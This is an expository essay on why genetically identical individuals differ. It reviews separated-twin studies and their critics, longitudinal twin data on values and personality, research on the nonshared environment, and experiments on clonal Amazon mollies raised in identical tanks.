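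The twin from the strict, religious home cared more about equality than her sister from the supportive one, although a strict home might seem more likely to teach respect for rank. Each sister's values matched her country better than her family. People may absorb such values more from schools, friends and workplaces than from parents, but the American twin may equally have been reacting against her upbringing.

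In other respects the sisters were much more alike. Both were highly conscientious and emotionally stable, with nearly identical self-esteem and similar mental health. Both were satisfied with their jobs, one as a government administrator and the other as a cook. Their IQs differed by 16 points, and several concussions that the American twin had suffered may have contributed to the gap.

This one pair is enough to show that genes do not fix a person's position between individualism and collectivism, but it cannot show how much the move to America contributed. On a trait for which identical twins reared together correlate at 0.50, about one pair in three differs by more than a standard deviation despite growing up in the same home. The pair's gap in IQ is not extraordinary either. Dolan gives the average gap for identical twins reared together as about 7 points, and if the gaps follow a normal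 distribution, about one such pair in fifteen would differ by 16 points or more.

More pairs would help, even if each one is ambiguous. Segal and Cortez (2014), in *Born in Korea-adopted apart*, studied another pair of Korean-born sisters, who grew up in the United States and France. If culture had no effect on values, each pair would be as likely to differ in the opposite direction to their countries' averages as in the same direction. The chance of ten pairs all differing in the same direction as the averages would then be about one in a thousand.

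### Objections to the separated-twin studies

Many twins described as "separated" knew each other. Joseph went through the 75 case histories in the three earliest studies, from 1937 to 1965. In 33% of the pairs, the twins were separated at the age of one or later, and in 75% they had contact while growing up. In 56%, at least one twin went to live with a relative, and in 23% the twins either lived together again for a year or more or grew up next door to each other. The Minnesota team published few life histories, so outside researchers can't make the same count for its pairs.

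Bouchard (2023), in *The Garden of Forking Paths*, replies that differences in contact make it possible to test whether contact matters. One of the critics, Susan Farber, had classified 39 pairs in the older studies as highly separated. Bouchard calculated an IQ correlation of 0.76 for these pairs, compared with 0.75 for all 82 pairs. He adds that a 1992 Swedish study found no effect of age at separation or years apart on twins' similarity in IQ.

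This is good evidence that contact did not produce the similarity in IQ, but it is weaker evidence about values. Twins can persuade each other to start or stop going to church much more easily than they can raise each other's IQ, and the Minnesota twins had about ten years on average between their reunion and the tests.

Relying on volunteers would also raise the correlation. Twins who are struck by how alike they are have more reason to answer an appeal for twins, and some pairs find each other only because a stranger mistakes one for the other. Bouchard planned to use fraternal twins reared apart as a control, since they too were volunteers and adoptees. If selection and similar homes produced the resemblance, separated fraternal twins should be about as alike as separated identical twins.

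The 1990 article did not report the results for fraternal twins, citing lack of space and the small number of fraternal pairs. Bouchard still gives the small sample as a reason, along with the aim of replicating earlier studies of identical twins. The mathematician David Bessis, in *Twins reared apart do not exist*, finds this hard to believe, since one more correlation would have taken almost no room and 30 pairs give an estimate only 37% less precise than 56 pairs. Joseph reports that IQ correlations from nearly the full sample, published after the study ended, did not differ significantly between identical and fraternal twins. He concludes that the study failed to detect any genetic influence on IQ.

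That conclusion is too strong. If the heritability of IQ were 0.70, as the 1990 article estimated, separated identical twins should correlate at 0.70 and fraternal twins at 0.35. With the final sample of 81 identical and 56 fraternal pairs, a standard test would find that difference significant about four times in five. The lack of a significant difference is therefore some evidence that 0.70 is too high, but it does not show that heritability is zero. For a trait with a heritability of 0.50, the same test would find a significant difference only about two times in five.

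The omission also matters less for personality, because the Minnesota team has published its main personality correlations for fraternal twins since the 1980s, as Joseph acknowledges in Mad in America.

Joseph also objects that separated twins shared a womb and still look alike. People may treat two women with the same face in much the same way, even if they live in different cities. Bouchard points to research that found unrelated look-alikes did not have similar personalities. He also argues that conditions in the womb tend to make identical twins different. Bessis thinks that a mother's drinking, smoking or illness would often harm both twins. Both could be right about different pregnancies, and studies of twins separated after birth cannot settle the matter.

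### Sorting pairs by schooling

In 2025 Jared Horvath and Katie Fabricant tested whether separated identical twins with very different schooling are less alike in IQ than those with similar schooling. If homes and schools hardly matter, the two groups should be about equally alike. PsyPost reports that the researchers searched a century of publications and found 87 pairs with individual IQ scores and details of their education. They scored each pair on differences in curriculum (a public school or a Catholic one, for example), teaching (such as schools in different countries) and years of schooling.

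| Schooling of the two twins | Pairs | Average IQ gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 52 | 5.8 points | 0.87 |
| Somewhat dissimilar | 25 | 12.1 points | 0.80 |
| Very dissimilar | 10 | 15.1 points | 0.56 |
| All pairs | 87 | 8.6 points | 0.80 |

For comparison, Beautiful Minds' *Schooling impacts IQ* gives typical gaps of 6 IQ points for identical twins reared together, 12 for other siblings and 16.9 for strangers. Twins reared apart with similar schooling were therefore as alike in IQ as twins reared together, and those with very different schooling were nearly as far apart as strangers.

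Caution is needed because only ten pairs had very different schooling. IQ may also partly affect years of education, since a twin who does well at school is likely to stay longer, and a concussion or illness could reduce both.

The gaps and correlations don't fit together well either. With the usual standard deviation of 15 points, a correlation of 0.80 implies an average gap of about 7.6 points, not 12.1. Either one of the two figures is wrong, or the scores of the 25 pairs in the middle group were spread much more widely than normal. A wider spread raises the correlation, which makes the twins look more alike than their gap suggests.

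Even so, the table shows how an average can hide an effect of the environment. In 60% of the pairs the twins had similar schooling, so the overall correlation of 0.80 mostly describes people whose education hardly differed. These figures are for IQ, which schools try to raise, and values may respond quite differently. But the correlations for traditionalism and religiosity are also averages over pairs whose upbringings may have been very similar or very different.

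### How different the homes were

Some of the homes were very similar. The brothers named James grew up in Ohio towns 70 miles apart, and each had an adopted brother called Larry and a dog called Toy. Bessis takes this as a sign that the two families had much the same background, which is more plausible than a genetic explanation. He also describes an adoption agency that deliberately placed identical triplets with a working-class, a middle-class and an upper-class family. Two of the three still ended up at the same community college.

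James Shields, who published an early study of separated twins in 1958, reported that the twins grew up in unrelated families in only twelve of his cases. In twenty of the others, one twin stayed with the mother. He warned that genetic influences might show up less clearly if the twins' environments were radically different.

Bouchard rejects this criticism for the Minnesota study. His team compared the homes of the separated twins with those of people who had not been adopted, mostly the twins' spouses, on 21 measures of family life. The twins' homes generally varied more. In 1990 the team had also examined nine ways in which twins' homes might match, and concluded that similar placement had little effect on the IQ correlations.

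This is a good answer to the claim that adoptive homes are unusually uniform. But the spouses' homes were ordinary too, mostly in a few Western countries in the twentieth century, so the comparison cannot show that either group covered the range of conditions people can grow up in. Bessis quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's caveat that such studies leave out criminal neglect, abuse and bleak orphanages, although Pinker generally thinks family environments matter less than people suppose. The studies also contain hardly any pairs like the Korean sisters, and none whose experiences differed as much as those of AI copies might.

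A small calculation shows how much the range of homes can matter. If genes contribute 4 units of variance to some value, chance and personal experience another 4, and the home 0.25, identical twins reared together will correlate at 4.25/8.25, or 0.52, and twins reared apart at 4/8.25, or 0.48. These correlations are close to the averages in the Minnesota table. A study of fifty pairs could not tell them apart, so its readers would conclude that the home hardly matters.

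Now suppose that the same kind of people grow up in homes that differ four times as widely. Variance increases with the square of the spread, so the home now contributes 4 units of variance. Twins reared together correlate at 8/12, or 0.67, and twins reared apart at 4/12, or 0.33. The average gap between separated twins is 37% larger, although their genes and their sensitivity to upbringing have not changed.

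## Studies that follow identical twins over years

A twin correlation measures how far apart twins are on the day they answer the questions. To learn how quickly they grew apart, researchers must test the same pairs again or compare twins of different ages. The average gap can change between tests, and so can which twin is ahead. Suppose Anna scores 10 points higher on tradition than her identical twin Maria at twenty, and Maria scores 10 points higher than Anna at thirty. The gap is the same size, but the original difference has reversed. If all pairs behaved like this, the twin correlation would be the same at both ages.

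### Whether the gap widens with age

Identical twins do diverge in some respects as they grow up, though slowly. *Parent‐ and child‐driven effects during the transition to adolescence* reports correlations between twins' perceptions of the home they shared, not between their values. Identical twins' perceptions of household chaos correlated at 0.67 at age nine, 0.65 at twelve, 0.58 at fourteen and 0.55 at sixteen. For parental discipline, the correlation fell from 0.54 to 0.46 over the same seven years. By the square-root rule, the gap between twins grew from 57% to 67% of the gap between strangers on household chaos, and from 68% to 73% on discipline.

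According to *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics*, the heritability of intelligence rises from about 40% in childhood to more than 60% in adulthood. Identical twins do not necessarily become more alike as a result, because their correlation also includes the share of variation due to their home, which can shrink as they get older. Plomin and Kawakami (2025), in *Nurture and Nonshared Environment in Cognitive Development*, write that the environmental influences that matter in adulthood are unique to the individual. If the genetic share rose from 0.40 to 0.60 while the home's share fell from 0.35 to 0.05, the correlation between identical twins would drop from 0.75 to 0.65.

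Callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt or of concern for other people's feelings, are closer to values. *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* follows twins at ages 7, 9, 12 and 16. Genes accounted for more than half of the variance at every age. At sixteen, 14% of the variance came from genetic influences already at work at seven, and 36% came from genetic influences that had not shown up at any earlier age. Identical twins share the late-acting genes too, so they go through much of the change between seven and sixteen together. Nonshared influences, which make twins differ, were mostly specific to one age, so whatever made one twin more callous at nine had largely stopped mattering by twelve. Some of this nonshared variance was probably measurement error, which doesn't carry over from one age to the next.

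The evidence on adult personality is mixed. *The importance of genotype-by-age interactions for the development of repeatable behavior* summarises long-term twin studies in which genetic variance stays fairly stable over life while environmental variance increases, making the environment the main source of differences in old age. If some of that environmental variance is not shared between twins, identical twins should become less alike.

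Beam and Sharp (2024), in *Person-Environment Fit Underlying Personality Development in Middle and Late Adulthood*, used Swedish twins aged 36 to 91 to test two ideas about how personality differences between twins develop. People tend to choose surroundings that suit them. A slightly more outgoing twin may take a job in sales, and the job may then make her more outgoing still, which would widen the gap. Alternatively, the job may only keep her as outgoing as she already was. The second idea generally described the development of differences within families better, for neuroticism, extraversion and openness. The twins' choices seemed to preserve the differences between them without enlarging them.

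### A model of how differences build up

A simple model helps to explain why some gaps grow and others stop growing. Let E(t) be the part of one twin's score at time t that comes from neither genes nor the home. At each step, some fraction φ of the previous value carries over and new experiences add a random amount with variance σ²:

E(t) = φE(t−1) + noise

If a twin comes back from a year abroad scoring 8 points higher on love of adventure and φ is 0.5, 4 of those points will remain after one step and 2 after two. If φ is 1, she will keep all 8 points for life, and later experiences will add to or subtract from them.

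Multiplying a quantity by φ multiplies its variance by φ², so the variance of the nonshared part is V(t) = φ²V(t−1) + σ². If φ = 0.5 and the variance starts at zero, it rises to σ², then 1.25σ², then 1.31σ². It levels off at σ²/(1 − φ²), or 1.33σ², where the amount lost at each step equals the amount added. If φ = 1, nothing is lost and the variance after t steps is tσ², so it reaches 10σ² after ten steps and keeps growing.

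If genes and the home together contribute a constant variance of 1.33σ², the twin correlation settles at 0.50 when φ is 0.5.

| Steps | Nonshared variance, φ = 0.5 | Gap between twins, as a share of the gap between strangers | Nonshared variance, φ = 1 | Gap between twins, as a share of the gap between strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ² | 65% | 1σ² | 65% |
| 2 | 1.25σ² | 70% | 2σ² | 77% |
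| 3 | 1.31σ² | 70% | 3σ² | 83% |
| 5 | 1.33σ² | 71% | 5σ² | 89% |
| 10 | 1.33σ² | 71% | 10σ² | 94% |

After one step, twins whose differences fade can't be told apart from twins whose differences last. After ten, the first group are still much more alike than strangers, while the second are hardly more alike than strangers. The speed of early divergence depends mainly on σ, the strength of new experiences, so it is a poor guide to where the divergence will end, which depends on φ, the persistence of differences.

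When nothing fades, strangers also grow further apart, so the gap between twins widens faster in absolute terms than the percentages suggest. It averages 3.6σ after ten steps, compared with 1.1σ after one. With φ = 0.5, the average gap never exceeds 1.3σ.

### How long a difference lasts

Estimating φ requires measuring the same twins twice. *Nonshared environment*, by the psychologist Robert Plomin (2024), cites a 2014 meta-analysis of personality by Briley and Tucker-Drob, which found that nonshared effects in adulthood correlate at about 0.50 across five years. Since identical twins raised together differ only in their nonshared effects, this is also the correlation between a pair's score difference now and its score difference five years later. If the differences are normally distributed, the twin who is ahead today will still be ahead in five years about two-thirds of the time, compared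 with half the time if differences did not last at all.

A correlation of 0.50 over five years matches φ = 0.5 with a step of five years, in which case twins' personalities would stop diverging within about ten years. The same correlation could also arise if twins had a lasting difference, set early in life, plus a temporary one of equal size that varies with mood and circumstances. This is the more natural reading of Plomin's remark that nonshared effects contribute equally to change and to continuity.

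Differences between twins might also accumulate from birth without ever fading, and a noisy questionnaire could hide this. Noise is different at every test, so it lowers the correlation between tests even when the real differences last. A questionnaire with a fairly ordinary reliability of about 0.76 would be enough to produce a correlation of 0.50 between the twin differences measured at thirty and at thirty-five. The table compares the three accounts' predictions for identical twins whose scores correlate at 0.50 at age thirty.

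| | Correlation of a pair's differences after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Identical-twin correlation at age 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All differences fade by half every five years | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Half of the variance is lasting, half passing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Nothing fades, and the questionnaire is noisy | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Two tests five years apart cannot show whether differences between twins fade, last or slowly accumulate. Researchers need a third round of testing after ten years or more to tell fading from lasting differences, and they need to compare twins in early and late adulthood to detect slow accumulation. Even thirty years of accumulation would only reduce the twin correlation from 0.50 to 0.40, widening the gap between twins from 71% to 78% of the gap between strangers. A study of fifty pairs at each age would usually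 miss a change that small.

If differences between twins do fade, allowing for noise also changes the estimate of how fast. Suppose the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8. Then 0.20 of the 0.50 apparently nonshared variance is noise, and only the remaining 0.30 could persist. Correcting for this raises an observed correlation of 0.50 between twin differences measured five years apart to 0.25/0.30, or 0.83. A difference then takes 19 years to shrink by half instead of five.

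Differences between twins seem to fade much sooner in childhood. *The Genetic and Environmental Origins of Learning Abilities and Disabilities* compares school abilities at ages seven and ten. Nonshared effects at the two ages correlated at 0.26 for English, 0.20 for mathematics, 0.11 for reading tests and 0.03 for general cognitive ability. For general cognitive ability, knowing which identical twin did better at seven therefore barely helps predict which will do better at ten. Shared effects from the home and school lasted longer, with correlations from 0.71 for English down to 0.30 for general cognitive ability.

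Depression in adults shows a similar pattern. Plomin describes a study by Bjørndal and colleagues of diagnosed depression between the ages of 28 and 38, in which the nonshared environment accounted for 59% of the change but only 17% of the continuity. However, depression comes in episodes, so it probably causes more temporary differences between twins than a lasting priority would.

### Which pattern fits values

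The correlations for values come from different sets of twins at different ages, not from the same twins tested repeatedly. They are 0.36 for the German children, 0.48 for the Canadian adults of about 24, and 0.53, on traditionalism, for the separated Minnesota twins of about 41. If differences in values had built up since birth without fading, a correlation of 0.48 at age 24 would have fallen to about 0.35 by 41, or to 0.40 if a quarter of the variance at 24 was noise. The observed correlations instead rise slightly with age.

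On this evidence, the differences between identical twins' values more likely level off than keep growing, and most of the gap is already there by about age nine. The support is weak because the studies differed in questionnaire and country as well as age, and because the small Minnesota sample is compatible with a true correlation of 0.35. The results for callous-unemotional traits also fit levelling off, since the nonshared influences on those traits rarely lasted from one test to the next.

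Two kinds of data are missing. The first is a record of twins' values before and after they leave home, when they stop sharing a household and often a town and a circle of friends. If σ rose suddenly at that age, twins would start to diverge again even if φ stayed the same, and testing them only as children or only in middle age would not reveal this. The second is three or more rounds of the same values questionnaire with the same twins. About a hundred identical pairs would be enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.25 from one of 0.50 after ten years. The study should also repeat the questionnaire within a few weeks, so that researchers can measure the noise and subtract it.

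### The search for causes

The model treats new experiences as random noise, but the noise could be ordinary events whose causes researchers can identify. Plomin traces the search for those causes to a 1976 book by John Loehlin and Robert Nichols on 850 sets of twins. They estimated that the environment accounted for at least half of the variance in personality, but that these environmental influences were almost uncorrelated within twin pairs, so growing up together did almost nothing to make children alike in personality. In 1981 Plomin and David Rowe named these influences the nonshared environment.

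In 1987 Plomin and Denise Daniels published a review that asked why children in the same family are so different. It appeared with 32 commentaries, none of which disputed that siblings differ, although many disagreed about the reasons. Plomin and Daniels listed possible sources:

- errors of measurement
- accidents, illnesses and trauma
- birth order and sex
- the way siblings treat each other
- differences in how parents treat each child
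- friends, teachers and others outside the family

An event that both twins go through, such as their parents' divorce, also counts if it affects them differently.

Plomin and Daniels proposed a test for any suspected cause of differences between siblings. Researchers must show that the experience differs between siblings, that siblings who differ in the experience also differ in the outcome, and that this link remains once genetic differences are ruled out. If parents are stricter with the more rebellious of two brothers, their strictness might have caused his rebellion, or his genes might have made him rebellious and his parents might be reacting to that. Studying identical twins rules out the genetic explanation, because parents who treat them differently cannot be responding to a difference in their genes.

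Most suspected causes fail this test. Eric Turkheimer and Mary Waldron reviewed the early studies in 2000 and found that measured differences in experience explained little. Plomin estimates that they explain about 1% to 2% of the variance. A ten-year study of 700 families, which included twins, full siblings, half-siblings and adopted children, reached the same conclusion. If identical twins correlate at 0.50, equalising the measured experiences that together account for 2% of the variance would raise the correlation to 0.52 and shrink the gap between twins from 71% to 69% of the gap between strangers.

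The most demanding study that Plomin describes followed 4,000 pairs of twins from preschool to adulthood. It included many measures of their environment and ratings of behaviour problems from parents, teachers and the twins themselves. Parents' reports on the environment in preschool, childhood and adolescence together predicted 0.2% of the nonshared variance in the problems the twins reported at 21. *What clinicians should know about the contribution of modern behavioral genetics* describes three decades of such research as having "largely come up empty-handed".

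Fading differences could explain part of this failure. If a personality difference between twins halves every five years, even a perfect measure of their differences at age 4 would predict less than 1% of the nonshared variance at 21. Researchers who look for causes in early childhood may be trying to explain differences that no longer exist. But fading doesn't explain the failure for adolescence. At the same rate, a perfect measure at 16 would predict 25% of the nonshared variance at 21, so the measures researchers actually used must have missed nearly everything that mattered.

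Some studies do find a link with parenting. Mullineaux, Deater-Deckard and colleagues visited 77 pairs of identical twins, aged six on average, twice over a year. The twin with more conduct problems received more negativity and less warmth from the mother. Genes cannot explain this difference, but the mother may have been reacting to a child who was already behaving worse for some other reason. *Differences in Parenting Behavior are Systematic Sources of the Non-shared Environment* argues that differences in parenting help make twins different. Plomin objects that the effects in that study were modest and disappeared when different people rated the parenting and the child's behaviour. A parent who is more irritated by one twin may report both harsher discipline and worse behaviour for that twin, creating a link in the ratings that need not exist in the family.

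Major events also explain little of the difference between twins. Kenneth Kendler and Lisa Halberstadt interviewed pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had ever had major depression. Only one pair blamed the difference on a single event, a motorcycle accident in adolescence, though the researchers had expected to find such events.

Plomin suggests that the nonshared environment may consist of a great many tiny influences, much as thousands of DNA variants, each with a minute effect, together make most traits heritable. These influences would be even harder to find than the genetic effects. Geneticists know that the differences they are looking for are in the DNA, but nobody has a list of all the experiences a person could have. Genetic effects also mostly add up, whereas the effect of one experience may depend on many others. For example, a sarcastic teacher might put one twin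 off school only because that twin's best friend had moved away the month before.

Averages may also hide effects that differ greatly between people. *Person-Specific Non-shared Environmental Influences* (2016) covers 21 pairs of identical twins who reported their feelings about school every day for two weeks. The strength of the nonshared influences varied greatly from person to person. A study that averages over such people could find a weak effect even if the experience mattered a great deal to a few.

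### The gloomy prospect

In 1987, Plomin and Daniels warned that the search might fail because the important experiences might be unsystematic, idiosyncratic or accidental, which they called a "gloomy prospect". Their example, which Morris (2025) retells in *Behavioral Genetics and Human Agency*, is Charles Darwin, who wrote that the voyage of the *Beagle* had determined his whole career and had depended on his uncle offering to drive him thirty miles to Shrewsbury. A researcher with excellent data on Darwin's parents, school and friends would not have found that cause, and knowing it would not help to predict anyone else's career.

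In 2000 Turkheimer declared that the "gloomy prospect" was true. In *The Unbearable Incoherence of Heritability*, an interview with the psychiatrist Awais Aftab, he points out that Plomin had raised the idea in order to dismiss it, and that "gloomy" describes the hopes of scientists rather than the lives of the people they study. He says researchers can see that experiences make people different but cannot separate the effects of particular experiences. He thinks the same is true of genes. He argues that nobody has found a gene for divorce because none exists. In his view, thousands of genes nudge people one way or another, and identical twins tend to end up in similar places because they share all the same nudges.

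Plomin now accepts that the nonshared environment is "real but random". By random he means unpredictable, which doesn't imply that the differences have no causes or that nobody will ever predict them. He admits that researchers may yet find systematic causes, for example by analysing data from wearable devices and online activity, which capture thousands of small events. He also argues that unpredictability isn't so gloomy, since treatments can work without anyone knowing what caused a problem.

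If identical twins differ only because of events that researchers have failed to measure, giving two people with the same genes the same experiences could in principle keep their values alike, but their values would still differ if chance inside each person also plays a part.

### Whether the remainder measures free choice

Turkheimer proposed another interpretation in a 2011 article, *Genetics and Human Agency*. He reasoned that if identical twins often differ on a trait, neither genes nor upbringing fixes it, so the nonshared variance indicates how much control people have over it. On this view, people have more control over their weight than their height, and more over their personality than their intelligence. Someone who accepts this view could say that identical twins have chosen their values to the extent that those values differ.

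Morris replies that twins often differ for reasons that neither of them controls. If lightning strikes one twin and damages her brain, the resulting difference in IQ is nonshared, but she did not choose it. He also notes that in Turkheimer's figures, 1 − rMZ is 0.5 for sexual orientation and 0.4 for criminality, which would imply that people have more choice about whom they are attracted to than about whether they commit crimes. Like heritability, 1 − rMZ describes a population, not any one person. Morris defends compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for what they do even though everything they do has causes.

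Morris has the better argument about nonshared variance as a measure of freedom. It also includes measurement error, so a researcher could make people look freer by using a worse questionnaire. Choice may still be one reason twins' values differ. A twin who reads about famine, thinks it over and decides to give away a tenth of her income has deliberately changed her priorities, while her sister may never have thought about the question. A twin study counts the effect of that decision as nonshared variance, along with the effects of chance events such as a lightning strike.

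### Differences that arise inside the twins

Apart from measurement error, the causes on Plomin's 1987 list were all things that happen to people. He now thinks that researchers should also look for random processes inside the body. One candidate is mutation. Cells sometimes make errors in copying their DNA when they divide, and an error early in pregnancy passes to all the cells that descend from the one in which it occurred. Identical twins differ on average by five such early mutations. Another candidate is methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that affects how active genes are. Across hundreds of thousands of DNA sites, identical twins' methylation correlates at only 0.14 on average, which makes them 93% as far apart as strangers by the square-root rule.

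Neither mutation nor methylation has yet explained much of the difference between twins' behaviour. Researchers have found more mutations than usual in certain regions of DNA from the brains of people with autism, but they can only examine brain tissue after death. Comparing blood from identical twins when only one has a disorder has had limited success. Differences in methylation could also result from different behaviour rather than cause it, because methylation can change in response to how people live. Mutations acquired before birth are better evidence, because a twin's later behaviour can't have caused them.

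Plomin adds a psychological version of the idea. The brain builds its picture of the world from incomplete signals, so two people can experience the same event differently. The twins who agreed less and less about how chaotic their home was may have been noticing different things in the same house. Here too it is hard to tell what came first, since a twin who is already anxious may notice more chaos.

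Studies of human twins can't show how much of the difference between twins comes from inside them, because their surroundings are never exactly the same. Biologists can get much closer by raising cloned animals alone in identical tanks.

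## Experiments on clonal animals raised in identical conditions

Twin researchers have to estimate how much genes and homes contribute and call the rest nonshared. A biologist who works with clones can hold both constant from the start, by raising genetically identical animals alone in the same kind of tank, at the same temperature and on the same food. Genes then cannot make the animals differ, and their surroundings can contribute very little. On the usual view of what makes individuals differ, they should behave alike, apart from momentary ups and downs. Any lasting differences must come from something else, perhaps the mother's condition before the birth, unnoticed differences in their surroundings, or developmental noise, which is random variation in how a body and brain grow.

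The same possible causes remain for the nonshared differences between human twins, most of which still have no known cause. But human twins come in pairs and live in uncontrolled conditions, whereas one clonal line of fish can supply a hundred genetically identical animals that researchers can observe from the day of birth.

### Repeatability

A fish that covers a lot of ground on Monday may only have had a lively Monday. Biologists therefore test each animal several times and split the variance in its behaviour into two parts. The among-individual variance, Va, measures how far apart the animals' own averages are. The within-individual variance, Vw, measures how much each animal's scores scatter around its own average. Repeatability is the share of the total that lies between individuals:

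R = Va / (Va + Vw)

If the average scores of the fish in a group have a variance of 4, and each fish's scores vary around its own average with a variance of 8, R is 4/(4 + 8), or 0.33. An R of 0 means that the fish do not differ in any lasting way, and an R of 1 means that each fish repeats its own score exactly.

R is also the correlation between two tests of the same animals, which is how the reliability of a questionnaire is measured. Twin researchers want high reliability so that they can trust their scores. For clones in identical tanks, the expected R is 0, and any value clearly above that needs an explanation. By the same square-root rule used for twins, if R is 0.33, the average difference between two tests of one fish is √(1 − 0.33), or 82%, of the average difference between tests of two different fish.

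Two R values are comparable only if they are based on the same kind of score. A fish's median speed over an hour is less affected by momentary variation than its speed over five minutes, so it gives a higher R for the same fish. The time between tests also matters, because if all the tests fall on one day, differences in behavior that last only that day will look like individuality.

### Fish isolated at birth

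Much of this work uses the Amazon molly, a small, all-female freshwater fish. According to *Predator exposure early in life shapes behavioral development and individual variation*, the species descends from a single cross between two related species about 100,000 years ago. A female needs sperm from a male of one of the parent species to start her eggs developing, but his DNA almost never enters them. Her young are therefore genetic copies of her and of each other, apart from rare mutations. They are born live and, unlike newborn mice, need no parental care, so an experimenter can move each one to its own tank at birth.

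Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, took 12 newborns from each of eight broods and split each brood's fish evenly among three groups. The mothers were clonal sisters from a single brood. Fish in the first group each lived alone from the first day. Fish in the second and third groups lived with three siblings for 7 and 28 days respectively, then alone. A sponge divided each tank into four compartments so that fish living alone could smell their neighbours but not see them, which protected them from the abnormal behaviour that some fish develop in complete isolation.

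At seven weeks, each fish swam alone in an unfamiliar round tank, and software measured the distance it covered in five minutes. Each fish took the test four times, once every other day.

| | Alone from birth | 7 days with siblings | 28 days with siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish tested | 31 | 31 | 32 |
| Variance among individuals | 19.4 | 18.0 | 11.4 |
| Variance within individuals | 39.4 | 30.9 | 26.2 |
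| Repeatability | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 95% interval for repeatability | 0.13 to 0.52 | 0.13 to 0.57 | 0.09 to 0.51 |

The researchers had predicted little or no repeatability in the activity of fish that lived alone, but lasting differences between individuals accounted for about a third of the variance. They had also expected company to change these differences, either increasing them if siblings became leaders and followers or reducing them if siblings copied one another. They found no clear evidence of either effect. After 28 days of company, the average lasting gap between two fish was about 77% as large as in the isolated group, but the variance estimates are so uncertain that this could easily be chance.

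The experiment doesn't rule out that living together can change how much clones differ. The fish could eat as much as they wanted, so siblings had little to compete for. Even those that had lived together longest spent three weeks alone before the test, long enough for some effects of company to wear off.

### When the differences begin

Many small accidents could have affected a fish by seven weeks, so in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) recorded fish from their first day of life. They put 40 newborn mollies into separate compartments and photographed each one every three seconds, 11 hours a day, for ten weeks. Camera failures, escapes and deaths left 26 fish with complete records.

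The fish already differed in swimming speed on day one, when the repeatability of their hourly median speed was 0.65 (interval 0.48 to 0.80). Body size did not explain the differences, and the researchers found no sign that fish from the same mother were more alike. The difference in speed between fast and slow swimmers grew over the ten weeks, and fish that were faster in the first week also tended to be faster in the tenth.

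The newborns' figure of 0.65 and the 0.35 for seven-week-olds in the 2017 experiment were measured differently, so the higher figure does not mean that newborns are more individual. Each hourly score for the newborns summarises 1,200 photographs of a fish in its own tank, while the earlier scores came from five minutes in an unfamiliar tank.

The experiment also doesn't prove that the differences existed at birth. Mollies are usually born around dawn, and the caretakers found them in the morning and moved them one at a time with a net. A newborn that was more stressed by the net might swim differently all day. Laskowski and colleagues accept that experiences in those first hours could have set off the differences. A brief fright would not explain why behaviour in the first week predicts behaviour in the tenth, unless it started a process that sustained itself.

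Laskowski and colleagues regard the widening differences between the fish as a sign of positive feedback. A slightly more active fish may find more food, which gives it more energy to be active. In the model that the previous section applied to human twins, each difference is multiplied by φ at every step, and new random influences are added. Positive feedback means that φ is above 1, so differences grow even without new random influences. The table follows a group of animals from week 1 to week 10, assuming that the variance between them starts at 1 and that chance adds 0.25 a week.

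| φ per week | Spread in week 10, relative to week 1 | Correlation between weeks 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (differences fade) | 0.6 | 0.00 |
| 1 (differences last) | 1.8 | 0.55 |
| 1.1 (differences feed on themselves) | 3.3 | 0.71 |

The mollies clearly do not fit the first row. The other two rows are much harder to tell apart, because individuals also diverge when differences merely last and new ones add to them. Laskowski and colleagues found that a fish's speed predicted its speed several weeks later more accurately as the fish got older, but this also happens when φ is 1. With 26 fish, a true correlation of 0.55 would produce estimates anywhere from about 0.21 to 0.77. The experiment is good evidence that early differences persist, but weaker evidence that they enlarge themselves.

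The scattered data on human values suggest a different pattern, in which the gap between identical twins levels off. But at ten weeks a molly is only about old enough to breed, so the gap between the fish may level off later too.

### Differences in offspring

A difference in swimming speed might matter little to the fish. In *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments*, Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues (2023) asked whether clones also differ in traits that affect how many descendants they leave. They separated 34 mollies at birth, filmed their activity and feeding for 28 days, and followed them until they were 280 days old. The fish produced 152 broods, and the researchers counted and measured 2,522 young.

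Some females consistently had larger young than others, with a repeatability of 0.40, and some consistently had larger broods, with a repeatability of 0.18. The trade-off between the size of the young and the size of the brood explained little of this. After the researchers allowed for the trade-off, the mother's size and the age at which she began to breed, repeatability was still 0.13 for the size of the young and 0.08 for the size of the brood. These values are small, but differences in each brood add up. A fish that has two more young than another in every brood will have had ten more after five broods.

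The behaviour of the young fish did not directly predict their later reproduction, but fish that spent more time feeding grew larger, and larger fish had larger young. Feeding time explained about 27% of the variance in final size, and size explained about 13% of the variance in the size of the young. If these two effects multiply, early feeding accounts for only 3% or 4% of the variance in the size of the young, far too little to detect directly in 34 fish. Activity, the more repeatable of the two behaviours, had no such link. Scherer and colleagues point out that their tanks gave the fish little reason to be active, since the food was always in the same place and reaching it was safe.

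### What the mother contributes

The finding that mothers made no difference came from 26 fish with eight mothers. In *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) used 107 fish from 13 mothers and got a different result. They recorded each fish for 12 hours a day over its first four weeks and measured its swimming speed and the share of time it spent near a refuge pipe. Half of each brood lived in water that flowed past a predatory fish. Twice a week the researchers fed the predator a small molly, so the water also carried the chemicals that injured fish release.

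The two behaviours had different origins. The mother's identity accounted for 66% of the variance in swimming speed (interval 37% to 89%), while differences between fish with the same mother accounted for only 6%. For refuge use, the mother accounted for 2% of the variance and differences between individual fish for 27%.

By the square-root rule, the lasting gap in speed between two sisters is about 29% of the gap between two fish with different mothers. For refuge use it is 96%. All of these fish, including the mothers, have the same genome, so which mother a fish was born to matters a great deal for its speed but hardly at all for its refuge use.

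The mothers were clones too, and had lived in similar conditions. The researchers recorded the mothers' swimming for a week before breeding, but it did not predict how their young swam. Gallagher and colleagues suggest that the mothers differed in the nutrients or hormones they passed to their eggs, or in chemical marks on their DNA. Sisters may also share a date of birth, and so any unusual laboratory conditions that week. The researchers adjusted for the time of year, but only by sorting it into four batches.

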